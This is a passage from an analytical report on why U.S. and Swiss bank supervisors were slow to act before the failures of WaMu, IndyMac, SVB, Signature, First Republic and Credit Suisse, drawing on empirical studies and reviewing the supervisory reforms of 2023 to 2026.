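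The FDIC first lowered First Republic's composite rating on 31 March, to 3. When it cut the rating to 5 on 28 April, the bank became subject to stricter borrowing terms at the Federal Reserve and could not borrow any more. California closed the bank three days later. A downgrade during a run can remove a bank's last source of cash, whereas an early one is confidential and gives the bank time to change.

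### An insurer with its own money at stake

The failures of Signature Bank and First Republic cost the insurance fund an estimated $18 billion, according to a report to Congress by the FDIC Office of Inspector General (2023). The FDIC had full access to both banks, whereas OTS had restricted its access to WaMu. It also set the two banks' ratings itself and did not need another federal agency's consent to act. It still moved slowly, which suggests that OTS's obstruction was only part of the reason for the FDIC's caution at WaMu.

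The FDIC's separate grades for risk to the insurance fund did not make it act sooner either. It graded Signature C, for heightened risk, from 2018 until mid-2022. An analyst at headquarters recommended a D in the second quarter of 2022, but the New York office disagreed and waited another quarter. Throughout, the FDIC told Signature's board that the bank's condition was satisfactory. A senior official explained that the insurance grade measures how a bank would fare under stress, while the composite rating gives more weight to its present condition. First Republic's insurance grade improved from C to B in 2021, as its uninsured deposits neared their peak.

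Both banks were well capitalized at every examination, so the capital-based rules of Prompt Corrective Action never required the FDIC to act. After First Republic failed, the FDIC Office of Inspector General (2023) suggested that regulators consider triggers based on measures other than capital.

The FDIC's record makes it harder to blame the delay at SVB mainly on the Federal Reserve's divided structure or on Quarles. A deregulatory mood in Washington could have influenced both agencies, but the FDIC's reviewers did not list it among the causes. They described officials who waited for a bank's finances to deteriorate before lowering its management rating, although under the FDIC's own manual examiners were supposed to act on weak management before that happened.

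## What the cases share, where they differ and what statistical studies show

The table compares the five failed banks. For each bank, it starts from the first clear warning about a weakness that later contributed to its failure, and it excludes rating cuts made after a run had begun.

| Bank | First clear warning | Strongest action on that weakness | Lag | Composite three months before failure | Main cause of delay |
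|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Mutual | August 2003: poor underwriting of home loans | Memorandum of understanding, September 2008 | 5 years 1 month | 3 | OTS took profits as proof of safety |
| IndyMac | 2005 examination: falling capital, concentration of risky loans | Restriction on brokered deposits, July 2008 | About 3 years | 3 | OTS took growth and profits as proof of good management |
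| Silicon Valley Bank | March 2019: deposits that could leave quickly | Management and composite ratings cut to 3, August 2022 | 3 years 5 months | 3 | Officials kept gathering evidence and seeking agreement |
| Signature | July 2019: breach of its own liquidity limits | Liquidity score cut to 3 and a matter for the board, October 2020 | 1 year 3 months, then nothing stronger for 29 months | 2 | FDIC managers waited for the finances to worsen |
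| First Republic | August 2022: examiners learned of a breached interest-rate limit but wrote no finding | None before the run | No action in 7 months | 2 | Examiners trusted growth and loyal clients |

A shorter lag does not mean better supervision. Signature's lag looks short because the FDIC took a mild step early and then stopped, and First Republic's is short because examiners recognised its main risk late. The lags also depend on which warning is counted as the first. IndyMac's would be about seven years if measured from 2001, when examiners informally raised concerns about inflated property valuations.

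### What recurs and what does not

In all five cases, supervisors judged a bank's future risks by its present condition. OTS cited profits at Washington Mutual and IndyMac, the San Francisco Fed cited SVB's government-backed bonds, and the FDIC cited Signature's cash and First Republic's tiny loan losses. These facts were mostly accurate, but they were weak evidence about the risks examiners had noticed.

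Management scores followed the same pattern. Seven months before failing, each of the five banks still had a management score of 2 or better, and First Republic had a 1. Yet this is the score that examiners can lower before any loss appears, as the FDIC's inspector general said of WaMu.

Most other explanations fit only some of the banks. Dependence on fees could have swayed OTS but not the Federal Reserve, and examiner vacancies were a problem at Signature but much less so at First Republic. Another agency obstructed the FDIC at WaMu, but not at IndyMac or in 2023. Tailoring cannot explain the failures of 2008 because it came a decade later.

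Each of these possible causes may have contributed to the delay where it occurred. With only five cases and more than five possible causes, comparing the cases is not enough to rank the causes. The comparison suggests, though, that a reform aimed at only one cause would have left much of the delay in the other cases.

All five banks also suffered runs. Historical evidence gives limited support to the defence supervisors sometimes offer, that a run was the real cause of failure. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Failures*, infer from the small amounts recovered after closure that most failed banks that had runs were probably already insolvent. That fits IndyMac and SVB better than Signature, whose main problem was a shortage of cash.

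### Why waiting can suit a supervisor

Suppose a supervisor must decide whether to act now or wait. Let p be the chance that the bank fails if the supervisor waits, and L the part of the resulting loss that acting now would avoid. Let C be the cost of acting, which includes lost lending, legal expenses and the risk that a public order frightens depositors. Acting now is worthwhile for the public when p × L is greater than C.

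The official who decides has different incentives. Restraining a bank that then survives draws complaints about a false alarm and brings blame F, while waiting brings blame B if the bank fails. An official who cared only about blame would act when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × F, where p is the probability that the bank fails. B is often small, for the reasons Amit Seru gave when explaining why individual supervisors are cautious.

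The figures below are invented. They assume that a failure brings an official twice as much blame as a false alarm.

| Invented example | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure if the supervisor waits | 5% | 40% |
| Loss that acting would avoid | $4 billion | $400 million |
| Expected benefit of acting | $200 million | $160 million |
| Cost of acting | $50 million | $100 million |
| Net benefit to the public | $150 million | $60 million |
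| Official's expected blame for acting | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Official's expected blame for waiting | 0.10 | 0.80 |

When a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing, the public gains more from early action, even though 19 out of 20 such banks would survive without it. The official prefers to wait until the chance of failure passes one in three. By then it is too late to prevent most of the loss that early action would have avoided, as it was at WaMu once the bank had made its riskiest loans. The official would act at 5 percent only if a failure brought more than 19 times as much blame as a false alarm.

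Successful supervision makes the problem worse, because when a restrained bank survives, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it needed restraining. An official who was right to intervene can therefore still be accused of overreacting.

This calculation fits the American cases, where supervisors made many findings but issued few orders, since F is small for a confidential finding. It also helps explain why the FDIC moved no faster when its own insurance fund was at stake, since the fund, not the examiner, pays for a failure. It fits First Republic less well. Examiners there did not write even a confidential finding about the bank's interest-rate exposure, apparently because they thought failure very unlikely, and changing their incentives would not by itself have corrected that estimate.

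### Credit Suisse, where the supervisor did intervene

Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, is a useful contrast because its supervisor repeatedly took formal action. The bank still collapsed, and the Swiss government arranged its takeover by UBS on 19 March 2023, nine days after SVB closed.

*Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis*, a December 2023 report by the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA), lists the actions FINMA had taken against Credit Suisse since 2012: 11 completed enforcement proceedings, nine reprimands and 16 criminal complaints. Between 2018 and 2022, FINMA also carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank and recorded 382 points that needed action, classing 113 of them as high or critical risks.

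FINMA argued that it had reached the limits of its legal powers. It asked for the power to fine banks and for a regime that would make senior managers personally accountable for their areas. The argument has some merit, since a bank can accept proceedings that bring no fine as a routine part of business. But extra powers help only if a supervisor is willing to use them, and American agencies, which could already impose fines, fined none of the five banks over the weaknesses that brought them down.

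In December 2024, a Swiss parliamentary commission of inquiry blamed Credit Suisse's collapse mainly on years of mismanagement by its directors and executives, and found that supervision by FINMA, the Swiss regulator, had been only partly effective. It also criticised FINMA for granting relief in 2017 that kept much of the effect of a stricter valuation of the parent bank's subsidiaries out of the parent's regulatory capital. Without that relief, the commission said, the parent would have fallen short of its capital requirements before the collapse.

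The relief weakens FINMA's defence because FINMA chose to grant it. The agency punished the bank's misconduct case by case but relaxed the requirements for the capital meant to absorb the bank's losses. Counting enforcement actions would therefore make FINMA look stricter than it was.

### Selection and the banks that survived

Inspectors general write material loss reviews only about banks that fail, so the reviews almost never describe a bank that fixed its problems after a warning. Judging whether supervisors usually respond too late also requires studying banks that received similar warnings and survived.

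*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) supplies much of this missing comparison. It uses confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations of about 10,000 American banks from 2000 to 2023. About 550 of those banks failed. More than 80 percent of the failing banks had faced a public enforcement action by a federal agency, compared with about 35 percent of the others. On these figures, roughly 440 banks failed after a public action and 3,300 survived one, so about seven in eight banks that faced one did not fail.

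Banks usually survive after a supervisor issues an order, and this is when complaints about a false alarm arise. Their survival does not show that the orders saved them. Some orders concern matters such as money laundering, and many of the banks would have survived anyway. Most banks with poor ratings also survived the next three years. Only 6 percent of those with a composite rating of 4 failed in that time, compared with 30 percent of those with a 5.

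The banks in this history also had unusually good ratings for failing banks. In the final year before a failure, 87 percent of composite ratings were 4 or 5, and only 7 percent were 1 or 2. WaMu, SVB, Signature and First Republic all kept a 3 or better until their last week or so. Correia and colleagues cite SVB as a rare failure with a rating of 2, although the Federal Reserve had lowered its rating to 3 seven months before it failed.

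One possible reason is that large banks with uninsured depositors can fail faster than supervisors can downgrade them. Another is that supervisors are slower to downgrade large banks. Correia and colleagues found that ratings worsened by about the same amount before failure in every size group, which is evidence against supervisors generally being more lenient with larger banks. But most of the banks they studied were small, and very few banks as large as SVB have ever failed.

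Accuracy in the final year is also a low standard, because supervisors normally choose when to close a bank. All but 28 of the 557 failures since 2000 happened on a Friday, the day the FDIC prefers. A very poor rating shortly before closure therefore partly reflects a decision supervisors are about to make.

The harder test is whether ratings give warning early enough to change the outcome. In the five years before failure, 52 percent of failing banks' ratings were still 1 or 2. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in conference slides also titled *Supervising Failing Banks*, compare ratings with simple measures from banks' published accounts. They score each by how often it ranks a bank that later fails as riskier than one that does not, so a coin toss would score 0.5. The scores below are from tests on data not used to fit the measures.

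| Measure | Failure within one year | Failure four to five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' ratings | 0.960 | 0.656 |
| Loan growth alone | 0.722 | 0.738 |
| Loan growth, solvency and funding | 0.936 | 0.778 |
| All of these together | 0.957 | 0.790 |

Confidential supervisory ratings predict bank failure better than published accounts do one year ahead, but four to five years ahead, a bank's loan growth alone is a better predictor than its rating. Correia and colleagues conclude that ratings are "reactive, rather than proactive". Ratings are meant to describe a bank's present condition, and supervisors use them that way, but they also largely determine when enforcement begins, so escalation tends to start late as well.

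Published accounts cannot replace judgement either. Only about 0.55 percent of banks failed between four and five years after any given date, so even a good warning measure will mostly flag banks that survive.

### What happens when supervision changes

Supervisors spend more time on banks in trouble, so comparing closely supervised banks with others would make supervision look harmful. Several studies avoid this problem by comparing banks whose supervision differed for reasons unrelated to their condition.

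The most drastic example comes from the savings and loan industry of the 1980s. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, studied the relocation of a regional supervisor, the Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock, to Dallas in September 1983. It moved for better transport links, but 37 of the 48 employees in its supervision division resigned instead of moving. That left two field agents to supervise almost 500 thrifts across five states. The rules stayed the same, so any change in these thrifts' behaviour relative to thrifts elsewhere should reflect the loss of supervision.

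The affected thrifts moved into commercial property, construction loans and similar investments, which Congress had recently allowed them to make. On average, the share of their assets in these riskier investments rose about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than at thrifts in other districts, and the difference exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. Thrifts at the time had net worth of only about 3.5 percent of assets, so modest losses on the extra loans could have wiped out many of them. Early in 1986, other districts sent 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week campaign, and the additional risk-taking stopped.

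Kandrac and Schlusche's findings suggest that the boom and collapse of Texas property and oil in those years do not explain the pattern. They found the same pattern when they compared Arkansas, which produced little oil, with neighbouring Missouri, and Texas thrifts behaved no differently from the district's others. In the published version of the study, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) report that the affected thrifts were more likely to fail, and that their failures cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close them.

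The visiting examiners in 1986 knew nothing about the thrifts beforehand, yet their arrival still had an effect. This complicates the case for long familiarity that emerged from the New York Fed. Knowing a bank helps examiners understand it, but the prospect of an examination can restrain managers even when the examiners are strangers. The experiment is less relevant to WaMu and SVB, which had many supervisors, or at least some, because it compares ordinary supervision with almost none.

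*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) examines smaller differences in supervisory attention. Each of the twelve Reserve Banks concentrates on the largest banking groups in its own district, and district boundaries have hardly changed since 1913. A group that ranks near the top by size in one district could therefore rank much lower in another. Time records from 2006 to 2014 show that groups near the top received more than twice as many hours of supervision as their size, complexity, performance and ratings would predict.

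The researchers then matched these groups with similar ones elsewhere. The groups that got more attention had bad-loan ratios 15 to 25 percent lower and steadier earnings, with the largest differences in downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn less. This suggests that closer supervision need not be expensive for banks, but the matching may have missed other differences, such as weaker competition for the largest bank in a region. It also excluded the largest groups, which have no close match, and it cannot show which of the supervisors' activities made the difference.

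*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) measured examiners' strictness rather than their hours, using the legal schedule under which federal and state examiners take turns at the same bank. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets and a rating of 3 or better, from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed this by upgrading more often. Since the bank and the rules were the same, much of the difference must have come from the examiners.

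Tougher ratings are not necessarily more accurate, but Agarwal and colleagues reported in a 2013 version of the study that banks with more lenient state examiners were later more likely to get into severe distress. They attributed the leniency to the states' concern for their local economies and to differences in staffing and funding. They found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks, a motive David Beim had suggested as one source of deference. However, a comparison of federal and state examiners would not reveal the effect of this motive if both groups were equally tempted by such jobs.

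### What strictness costs and when delay is justified

Correia and colleagues used the same rotation to estimate the effect of stricter examiners during the financial crisis. Banks that happened to be due for a federal examination in the 18 months after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 had previously looked similar to those that were not. The table gives the estimated effect of being assigned the stricter examiner for about 3,600 state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets.

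| Outcome, mid-2008 to 2013 | Effect of stricter supervision | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a public enforcement action | 5.7 points higher | 18% |
| Chance of failure | 3.2 points higher | 3.4% |
| Time from Lehman's failure to closure, if the bank failed | 432 days shorter | 962 days |
| Cost to the insurance fund, if the bank failed | 9 points of assets lower | 22% of assets |
| Growth in lending | 5.8 points lower | 14% |

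Stricter supervision made banks more likely to fail because examiners made them admit losses they already had. In the wider sample, failing banks' capital fell by about 9 percent of assets over their last five years. About 4 percentage points of that appeared only when banks revised accounts they had already filed, often just after an examination. Strict examiners also made banks pay out less in dividends, which left more money to absorb losses.

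The estimated saving to the insurance fund is much less certain than the other estimates because it rests on only 116 failures. Faster closure explains at most about a third of the saving. The rest probably came from banks that had kept more of their earnings, had more accurate accounts or were healthier when they closed. The figures for faster closure imply that each year of delay raises the cost of a failure by as much as 2.7 percent of the bank's assets. At that rate, the 53 days that IndyMac gained by backdating its capital would have cost about $124 million, though IndyMac was far larger than the banks in the study.

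The fall in lending is the main argument for patience. Some of it was probably healthy, since banks stopped renewing loans to borrowers who could not repay. But business loans, which had defaulted less than property loans, also fell, and the banks closed branches and cut staff. In a recession, sound borrowers may find it hard to replace a lender. By the end of 2018, the surviving banks showed no measurable difference in lending, so the decline seems to have been temporary, though it came when credit was scarcest.

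Closing a bank early in a crisis can also mean selling it on poor terms. Failed banks attracted one-third to one-half as many bidders and bids in 2009 to 2011 as in 2012 to 2014. Correia and colleagues accept that some temporary forbearance can be the best policy in a crisis, and take no position on whether American supervision is too strict or too lenient overall.

This defence applies to banks that already hold their bad loans, at a time when credit is short. It partly excuses OTS's restraint in the summer of 2008, but does little to excuse OTS in 2005 or SVB's supervisors in 2021, when credit was plentiful and the banks were still adding to their risks. The results of Hirtle and colleagues suggest that closer supervisory attention in ordinary times need not reduce a bank's growth.

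A supervisor that gives a weak bank more time also needs accurate accounts of the bank's condition, so that it can stop waiting if the losses grow. Correia and colleagues show how much the accuracy of those accounts depends on examiners who insist on corrections, which is the opposite of what OTS did at IndyMac.

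## Attempts to make supervisors act sooner, from capital triggers to the 2026 rules

In 1991, after the savings and loan crisis, Congress first tried to make supervisors act sooner by tying their actions to a bank's capital. Since the bank failures of 2023, reformers have focused on what supervisors do before capital falls, particularly on when they must escalate a finding and which findings examiners may issue.

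### Forbearance in the 1980s and the 1991 law

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, had made fixed-rate mortgages for up to 30 years and funded them with deposits that customers could withdraw much sooner. When short-term interest rates rose above the rates on those mortgages around 1980, the thrifts began to lose money. Many would have been insolvent if they had valued their mortgages at market prices. Their federal regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, cut their minimum capital requirement from 5 percent to 4 percent in 1980 and to 3 percent in 1982. When a thrift sold a loan at a loss, the board also let it spread that loss over many years.

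The Bank Board left insolvent thrifts open because closing them all would have cost more than the thrift insurance fund held, and because lower interest rates might have rescued many of them. Rates did fall, and some thrifts recovered. But the owners of a thrift with almost no capital could keep the profit on a risky loan and leave any loss to the insurer. The thrifts that lost their supervisors in the 1983 move to Dallas made more of these loans. The crisis eventually cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

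The 1991 law created Prompt Corrective Action to stop supervisors from repeatedly postponing action in this way. A mandatory rule also protects the official who applies it, since critics can hardly call an action a false alarm when the law required it. A companion provision, section 39, required the agencies to set standards for matters other than capital, such as internal controls, lending and interest rate exposure. In 1994 Congress let the agencies issue these standards as guidelines instead of regulations, which gave them much more discretion over this part of the law.

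### Why capital triggers came too late

Prompt Corrective Action restricted only one of the five failed banks, IndyMac, and only for its last ten days, after OTS had helped it postpone its drop to a lower capital category.

Washington Mutual's reported capital lagged behind its condition because the bank did not record large losses until borrowers fell behind, years after it had made the loans. Its parent then added to its capital in 2008. At SVB, regulatory capital did not reflect the fall in the value of the bank's bonds. The capital triggers still excluded losses from rising interest rates three decades after such losses had set off the savings and loan crisis.

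In 2011, after the financial crisis, GAO reviewed the Prompt Corrective Action regime. It found that banks that had gone through the regime before failing cost the insurance fund about as much, relative to their assets, as failed banks that had not. It also found that measures of earnings, asset quality and liquidity helped to predict failure. In 2024 GAO again concluded that the regime had not achieved one of its main goals, preventing widespread losses to the fund.

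The triggers still help late in a bank's decline by giving supervisors firm legal grounds to close it. Correia and colleagues' estimates suggest that faster closure saves the fund money. But a trigger that works only at that stage cannot stop a bank from making the loans or buying the bonds that ruin it.

### Earlier indicators

In 2011 GAO recommended that the regulators consider adding triggers based on something other than capital. After SVB failed, GAO noted that they had considered the idea but not adopted it (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). GAO then turned to Congress, suggesting triggers based on interest-rate risk, concentrated assets or poor management. By February 2026 Congress had not acted.

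Supervisors could have identified early, by their fast growth, two of the banks that failed in 2023. From 2019 to 2021, SVB's assets grew by 198 percent and Signature's by 134 percent, compared with a median of 33 percent at 19 similar banks.

False alarms are the main difficulty. As a hypothetical example, suppose a trigger flagged 80 percent of the 0.55 percent of banks that fail four to five years later, and 10 percent of the rest. Among 10,000 banks, it would flag 44 that later failed and about 995 that did not, so only about one flagged bank in 24 would fail. A trigger this imprecise could reasonably require a special examination or a temporary limit on growth, but not the sale of assets or the removal of managers.

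Banks can also manipulate the measure. SVB changed its model's assumptions, and Signature raised a limit it had breached. Triggers based on published growth or the share of uninsured deposits would be harder to evade than those based on a bank's internal models and limits. But a supervisor can help a bank evade even a simple threshold, as happened with IndyMac's backdating.

### Escalation procedures after 2023

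GAO's 2024 report on SVB and Signature found that the Federal Reserve's procedures often gave examiners no measurable criteria for recommending an enforcement action. According to American Banker, Federal Reserve staff told GAO that informal pressure had made SVB replace its board chair, chief risk officer and treasurer and take risk management into account in bonuses. GAO still judged the supervisors' actions inadequate. The pressure had not changed how much cash the bank held or how exposed its bonds were to higher rates.

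GAO recommended clearer procedures with measurable criteria. In August 2026, Federal Reserve staff told GAO they were still evaluating their procedures and had run training on writing effective findings. GAO kept the recommendation open, nearly two and a half years after making it.

The FDIC moved faster, telling examiners in August 2023 to consider escalating any concern that recurred or remained uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle. This instruction would have applied to Signature as early as 2019. But the FDIC managers overseeing Signature knew that the liquidity findings kept recurring and chose not to escalate, so an instruction to "consider" escalation might have changed little. FDIC officials told GAO that they planned to make escalation the expected response.

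A second GAO report, in November 2024, found that the FDIC had no central system for tracking its recommendations and no formal meetings to consult examination teams before deciding whether to escalate. Such meetings might have helped at Signature, where regional managers held back a harsh letter for eight months. But they could also dilute findings, as David Beim's interviewees at the New York Fed complained. Their effect depends largely on whether participants must record the examiners' view and a decision by a set date.

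GAO also noted again that the Federal Reserve lacked enforceable governance standards under section 39. The Federal Reserve neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendations. The FDIC accepted two of the three addressed to it but rejected the third, which called for requiring the rotation of large banks' case managers.

Michael Barr promised supervision with more "speed, force, and agility". In his letter introducing the Federal Reserve's 2023 review, he proposed that a bank with poor risk management might have to hold extra capital or liquidity until it improved, or face limits on dividends or executives' bonuses. SVB had needed extra liquidity in August 2022. Barr also wanted supervision to intensify more smoothly as a bank grew. But he stepped down as vice chair for supervision in February 2025, before another large failure had tested his approach, so little evidence shows whether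 it changed how quickly examiners acted.

Publicity might also make supervisors act sooner. *If Only We Knew the Problems Facing America's Banks*, a 2024 opinion piece in Advisor Perspectives, argued for more transparency about what supervisors had found. Publishing those findings could set off a run, as happened at IndyMac after a senator published his doubts about the bank.

### The Federal Reserve's new instructions

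Michelle Bowman, who became vice chair for supervision in June 2025, thought examiners spent too much effort on minor faults. That October, *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025) told Federal Reserve staff to prioritize "material financial risks" and not to focus too much on procedures and documentation. For lesser problems, examiners could make non-binding "supervisory observations", which the Federal Reserve had told them in 2013 to stop using.

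Several of these instructions would have mattered at the failed banks. Examiners must close a finding as soon as the bank has fully fixed the problem, without waiting to see whether the repair lasts. They must normally accept the bank's internal audit as proof of the fix unless they rate that audit unsatisfactory. These rules should clear findings that linger after the work is done, but they also bring back some of the risk seen at Washington Mutual, where OTS closed its finding on loan officers' pay too early.

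Examiners can no longer give a bank's management score more weight than its other scores. This instruction would have made it harder to justify downgrading SVB's composite rating to 3 in August 2022, because the downgrade was due to its management and its liquidity score was still 2. GAO, by contrast, had suggested poor management as a possible trigger for mandatory action.

The memo also requires a senior official's approval for reviews that compare several large banks. Such a comparison might have alarmed First Republic's examiners, who did not know that its exposure to higher rates was 20 times the median for large banks. Examiners may also no longer require a bank to pledge assets to the Federal Reserve's discount window in advance as a condition of borrowing there later, although SVB's failure to do so left it short of cash during its run.

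In November, the Federal Reserve (2025) also revised its rating system so that one "Deficient-1" grade no longer stops a large banking group from counting as "well managed", and it no longer presumes that such a grade will lead to an enforcement action. SVB's parent received a "Deficient-1" for governance in August 2022, and that grade was the basis for the limits on the group's expansion and the planned memorandum of understanding.

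### The legal test for a finding

On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a joint rule on findings and enforcement. The rule took effect on 2 November. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve did not join it but has adopted comparable standards through guidance.

Under the text published by the OCC (2026), examiners may issue an MRA on either of two grounds. One is "an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law or regulation". The other is a practice "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" that also meets a test of harm. The practice must already have materially harmed the bank's financial condition or be one that, "if continued, could reasonably be expected to, under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions", do either of the following:

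- "materially harm the financial condition of the institution"
- "present a material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund"

An enforcement action for an unsafe or unsound practice requires a higher probability of harm, which must be "likely". The agencies declined to define "likely" as a numerical probability. They also said that the threshold for material harm falls as a bank's size, complexity and other risks increase, so examiners can cite a large bank for a smaller proportional loss than they could a community bank.

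The Federal Reserve rewrote its standards in its *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), issued in April, and added guidance on further subjects in September. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises banks, welcomes the new threshold for enforcement actions and describes it as "quite a high standard" in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026).

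| Supervisor's tool | OCC and FDIC rule | Federal Reserve principles, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MRA on safety grounds | Imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material harm, or has done so | Weakness that would create "a significant probability of significant harm", or has caused such harm |
| Enforcement action for an unsafe practice | Imprudent practice likely to cause material harm, or that has done so | "Abnormal probability of abnormal harm" |
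| Supervisory observation | For lesser weaknesses; the bank need not respond | For lesser weaknesses, and usually for those a bank finds itself and promptly starts to fix |

The joint rule also makes it harder for examiners to escalate a problem because a bank has repeatedly failed to fix it. If a bank ignores the same observation year after year, examiners cannot turn it into an MRA for that reason alone. They also cannot require a plan to address the observation or track whether the bank acts on it, though they may use the underlying facts in its ratings. Failure to correct an MRA is not by itself an unsafe practice, so examiners need fresh proof of possible harm at each step. This protects banks from demands that become more serious only because time has passed. But at Washington Mutual and Signature, the repetition was evidence that management would not correct its faults.

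### SVB's findings under the new tests

The OCC and the FDIC say their test for an MRA could have addressed the risks that brought SVB down. They argue that throughout 2022 examiners could have treated a large rise in interest rates as "reasonably foreseeable" and cited a bank for being vulnerable to it. The agencies' joint rule would not have applied to SVB, because the Federal Reserve supervised the bank, but the rule is the clearest version of the new approach. The table applies the rule to SVB's liquidity and governance findings, by subject, and to a finding that supervisors could have written about the liquidity shortfall but did not.

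| Subject | Would it qualify for an MRA? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic contingency plan and untested sources of cash, November 2021 | Yes | The agencies give inadequate contingency funding as an example of a risk to the insurance fund |
| Weak stress test and poor sorting of deposits, November 2021 | Probably | Large, concentrated deposits made sudden withdrawals foreseeable |
| Weak checks by risk staff and auditors on liquidity, November 2021 | Probably only together with the faults above | The checks mattered because they had missed those faults |
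| Board oversight, risk management and internal audit, May 2022 | Doubtful alone; yes if tied to the breached interest-rate limits | Poor process must lead to foreseeable financial harm |
| $18 billion shortfall against the 30-day liquidity rule, August 2022, never cited | Yes | An apparent breach of a banking regulation with serious financial consequences |

Most of the liquidity findings should therefore still meet the test. The governance findings are the most likely to fail it, because examiners described how the bank was run rather than a particular loss. Examiners could have met the test by connecting the board's weak oversight to the interest-rate limits that SVB had been breaching since 2020. That would have been a better finding, but examiners would have had to understand the interest-rate risk, which they had postponed examining.

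The Federal Reserve's more lenient treatment of problems that banks identify themselves is a greater danger. In April 2022 SVB gave supervisors its own list of weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk. That August its internal stress test revealed the $18 billion gap, and the bank already had a plan to expand its borrowing. Under this policy, if examiners had judged the repairs reasonable, as they did the borrowing plan, they might have treated both problems as observations. The policy gives banks a reason to be candid, which supervisors need, but at SVB it would have formalized the deference that let the gap stay open.

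An enforcement action would have been even harder. In August 2022 supervisors agreed that SVB's safety was not yet under threat, so they could hardly have found an abnormal probability of abnormal harm. One part of the new approach might have shown them that the bank was in worse condition than they believed. The Federal Reserve is developing numerical tests under which a loss would count as significant harm if it left a bank less than well capitalized at market value. SVB would have failed such a test by September 2022, when its unrealized losses were 110 percent of its capital. The tests would catch unrealized losses that Prompt Corrective Action misses, although examiners would still have to decide how to respond.

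### Whether fewer findings lead to faster action

Bowman argues that examiners who pursue fewer, more serious problems will deal with them sooner. "Our supervisory approach is not about narrowing our focus—it is about sharpening it," she said in a Federal Reserve statement (2025). In her January 2026 speech, *Modernizing Supervision And Regulation*, she warned that supervision can drift towards subjective or tangential issues.

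SVB's record gives her some support. Of its 31 open findings, 18 concerned technology, compliance or trust services, none of which caused the failure. If examiners had downgraded most of those 18 to observations, the bank's directors would have had a much shorter list, and liquidity would have stood out.

First Republic is a strong counterexample. It had only two open recommendations before its run, yet examiners still overlooked the seriousness of its interest-rate risk, so a short list helps only if it includes the right problems. SVB's supervisors did cite liquidity in two of their most urgent findings in 2021, but most of the delay came afterwards.

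Critics of the joint rule told the OCC and the FDIC that weak policies and procedures can give early warning of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this did not match their supervisory experience, but evidence from the failed banks suggests the critics were right. Signature's inadequate plan for raising cash, first criticised in 2019, hampered it on the day of its run, and Washington Mutual's loan checks were poor years before its losses. Examiners can still cite such faults if they show how harm could follow, so the rule's effect will depend heavily on how much proof their superiors demand.

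The OCC acknowledges that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a failure. It considers this unlikely and thinks closer attention to major risks might make failures rarer. It expects banks to save more than $100 million a year by handling fewer MRAs. At $100 million a year, a delay that added $1 billion to the cost of one failure would cancel ten years of savings. For comparison, SVB's failure cost the insurance fund about $16 billion.

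### Examiners' incentives and fewer staff

Daniel Tarullo, who led the Federal Reserve's supervision after the 2008 crisis, fears that examiners will learn not to press banks. He said in Mint's *How Trump’s ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* that examiners come to see that "people who push a little bit harder on the banks, they get reprimanded". The article reports that some examiners were sidelined or taken off the job after banks complained to Bowman. That claim comes from unnamed people, so it is weaker evidence than a published policy. But the April 2026 principles do encourage banks to tell senior supervisors when examiners depart from the principles.

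In the earlier model of blame, the official acted once the chance of failure passed one in three. If complaints from banks doubled the blame for a false alarm, the official would wait until the chance reached one in two.

Bowman's changes could also work in the other direction. If clearer responsibility doubled the blame for waiting and left the blame for a false alarm unchanged, the official would act at a one-in-five chance. It is not yet known which effect will be stronger, but a bank can complain about an examiner immediately, while a neglected bank may not fail for years.

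Bowman also moved to cut the Federal Reserve's regulatory staff by about 30 percent, mostly by not replacing people who left, according to The Independent's *Federal Reserve releases new guidance for bank oversight* (2025). Barr, who remained a Fed governor, said this would slow supervisors' responses and make it harder for them to look ahead. Some reduction could be harmless, because examiners will need less time if they have fewer findings to write and check. But Hirtle and colleagues found fewer bad loans at banks that received more hours of supervision. The Fed also took about 20 months to give SVB a full large-bank team, and with fewer people it may struggle to assemble the next one any sooner.

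### Five regions and fewer committees

On 6 October 2026 Bowman announced that the Federal Reserve would organise supervision into five regions instead of twelve Reserve Bank districts, with one leader responsible for all supervision in each region. According to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026), the regions will follow state boundaries, and examiners will keep their current offices and bank assignments. Bowman planned to start interviewing candidates for the regional posts in early 2027.

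Bowman bases her case on Starling's finding that unclear authority had delayed action at SVB. She said the Federal Reserve's many committees had become "a source for plausible deniability" (The Standard, *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*). Officials spent seven months on SVB's memorandum of understanding, which supports her argument. A regional leader could have set a deadline and been held accountable for missing it, though the Board's lawyers and California's regulator would still have had to review the text. Bowman has also called for new reporting practices, but reports to senior officials are unlikely to be enough on their own. Senior officials did not make SVB raise cash even after its supervisory team wrote a memorandum in December 2022.

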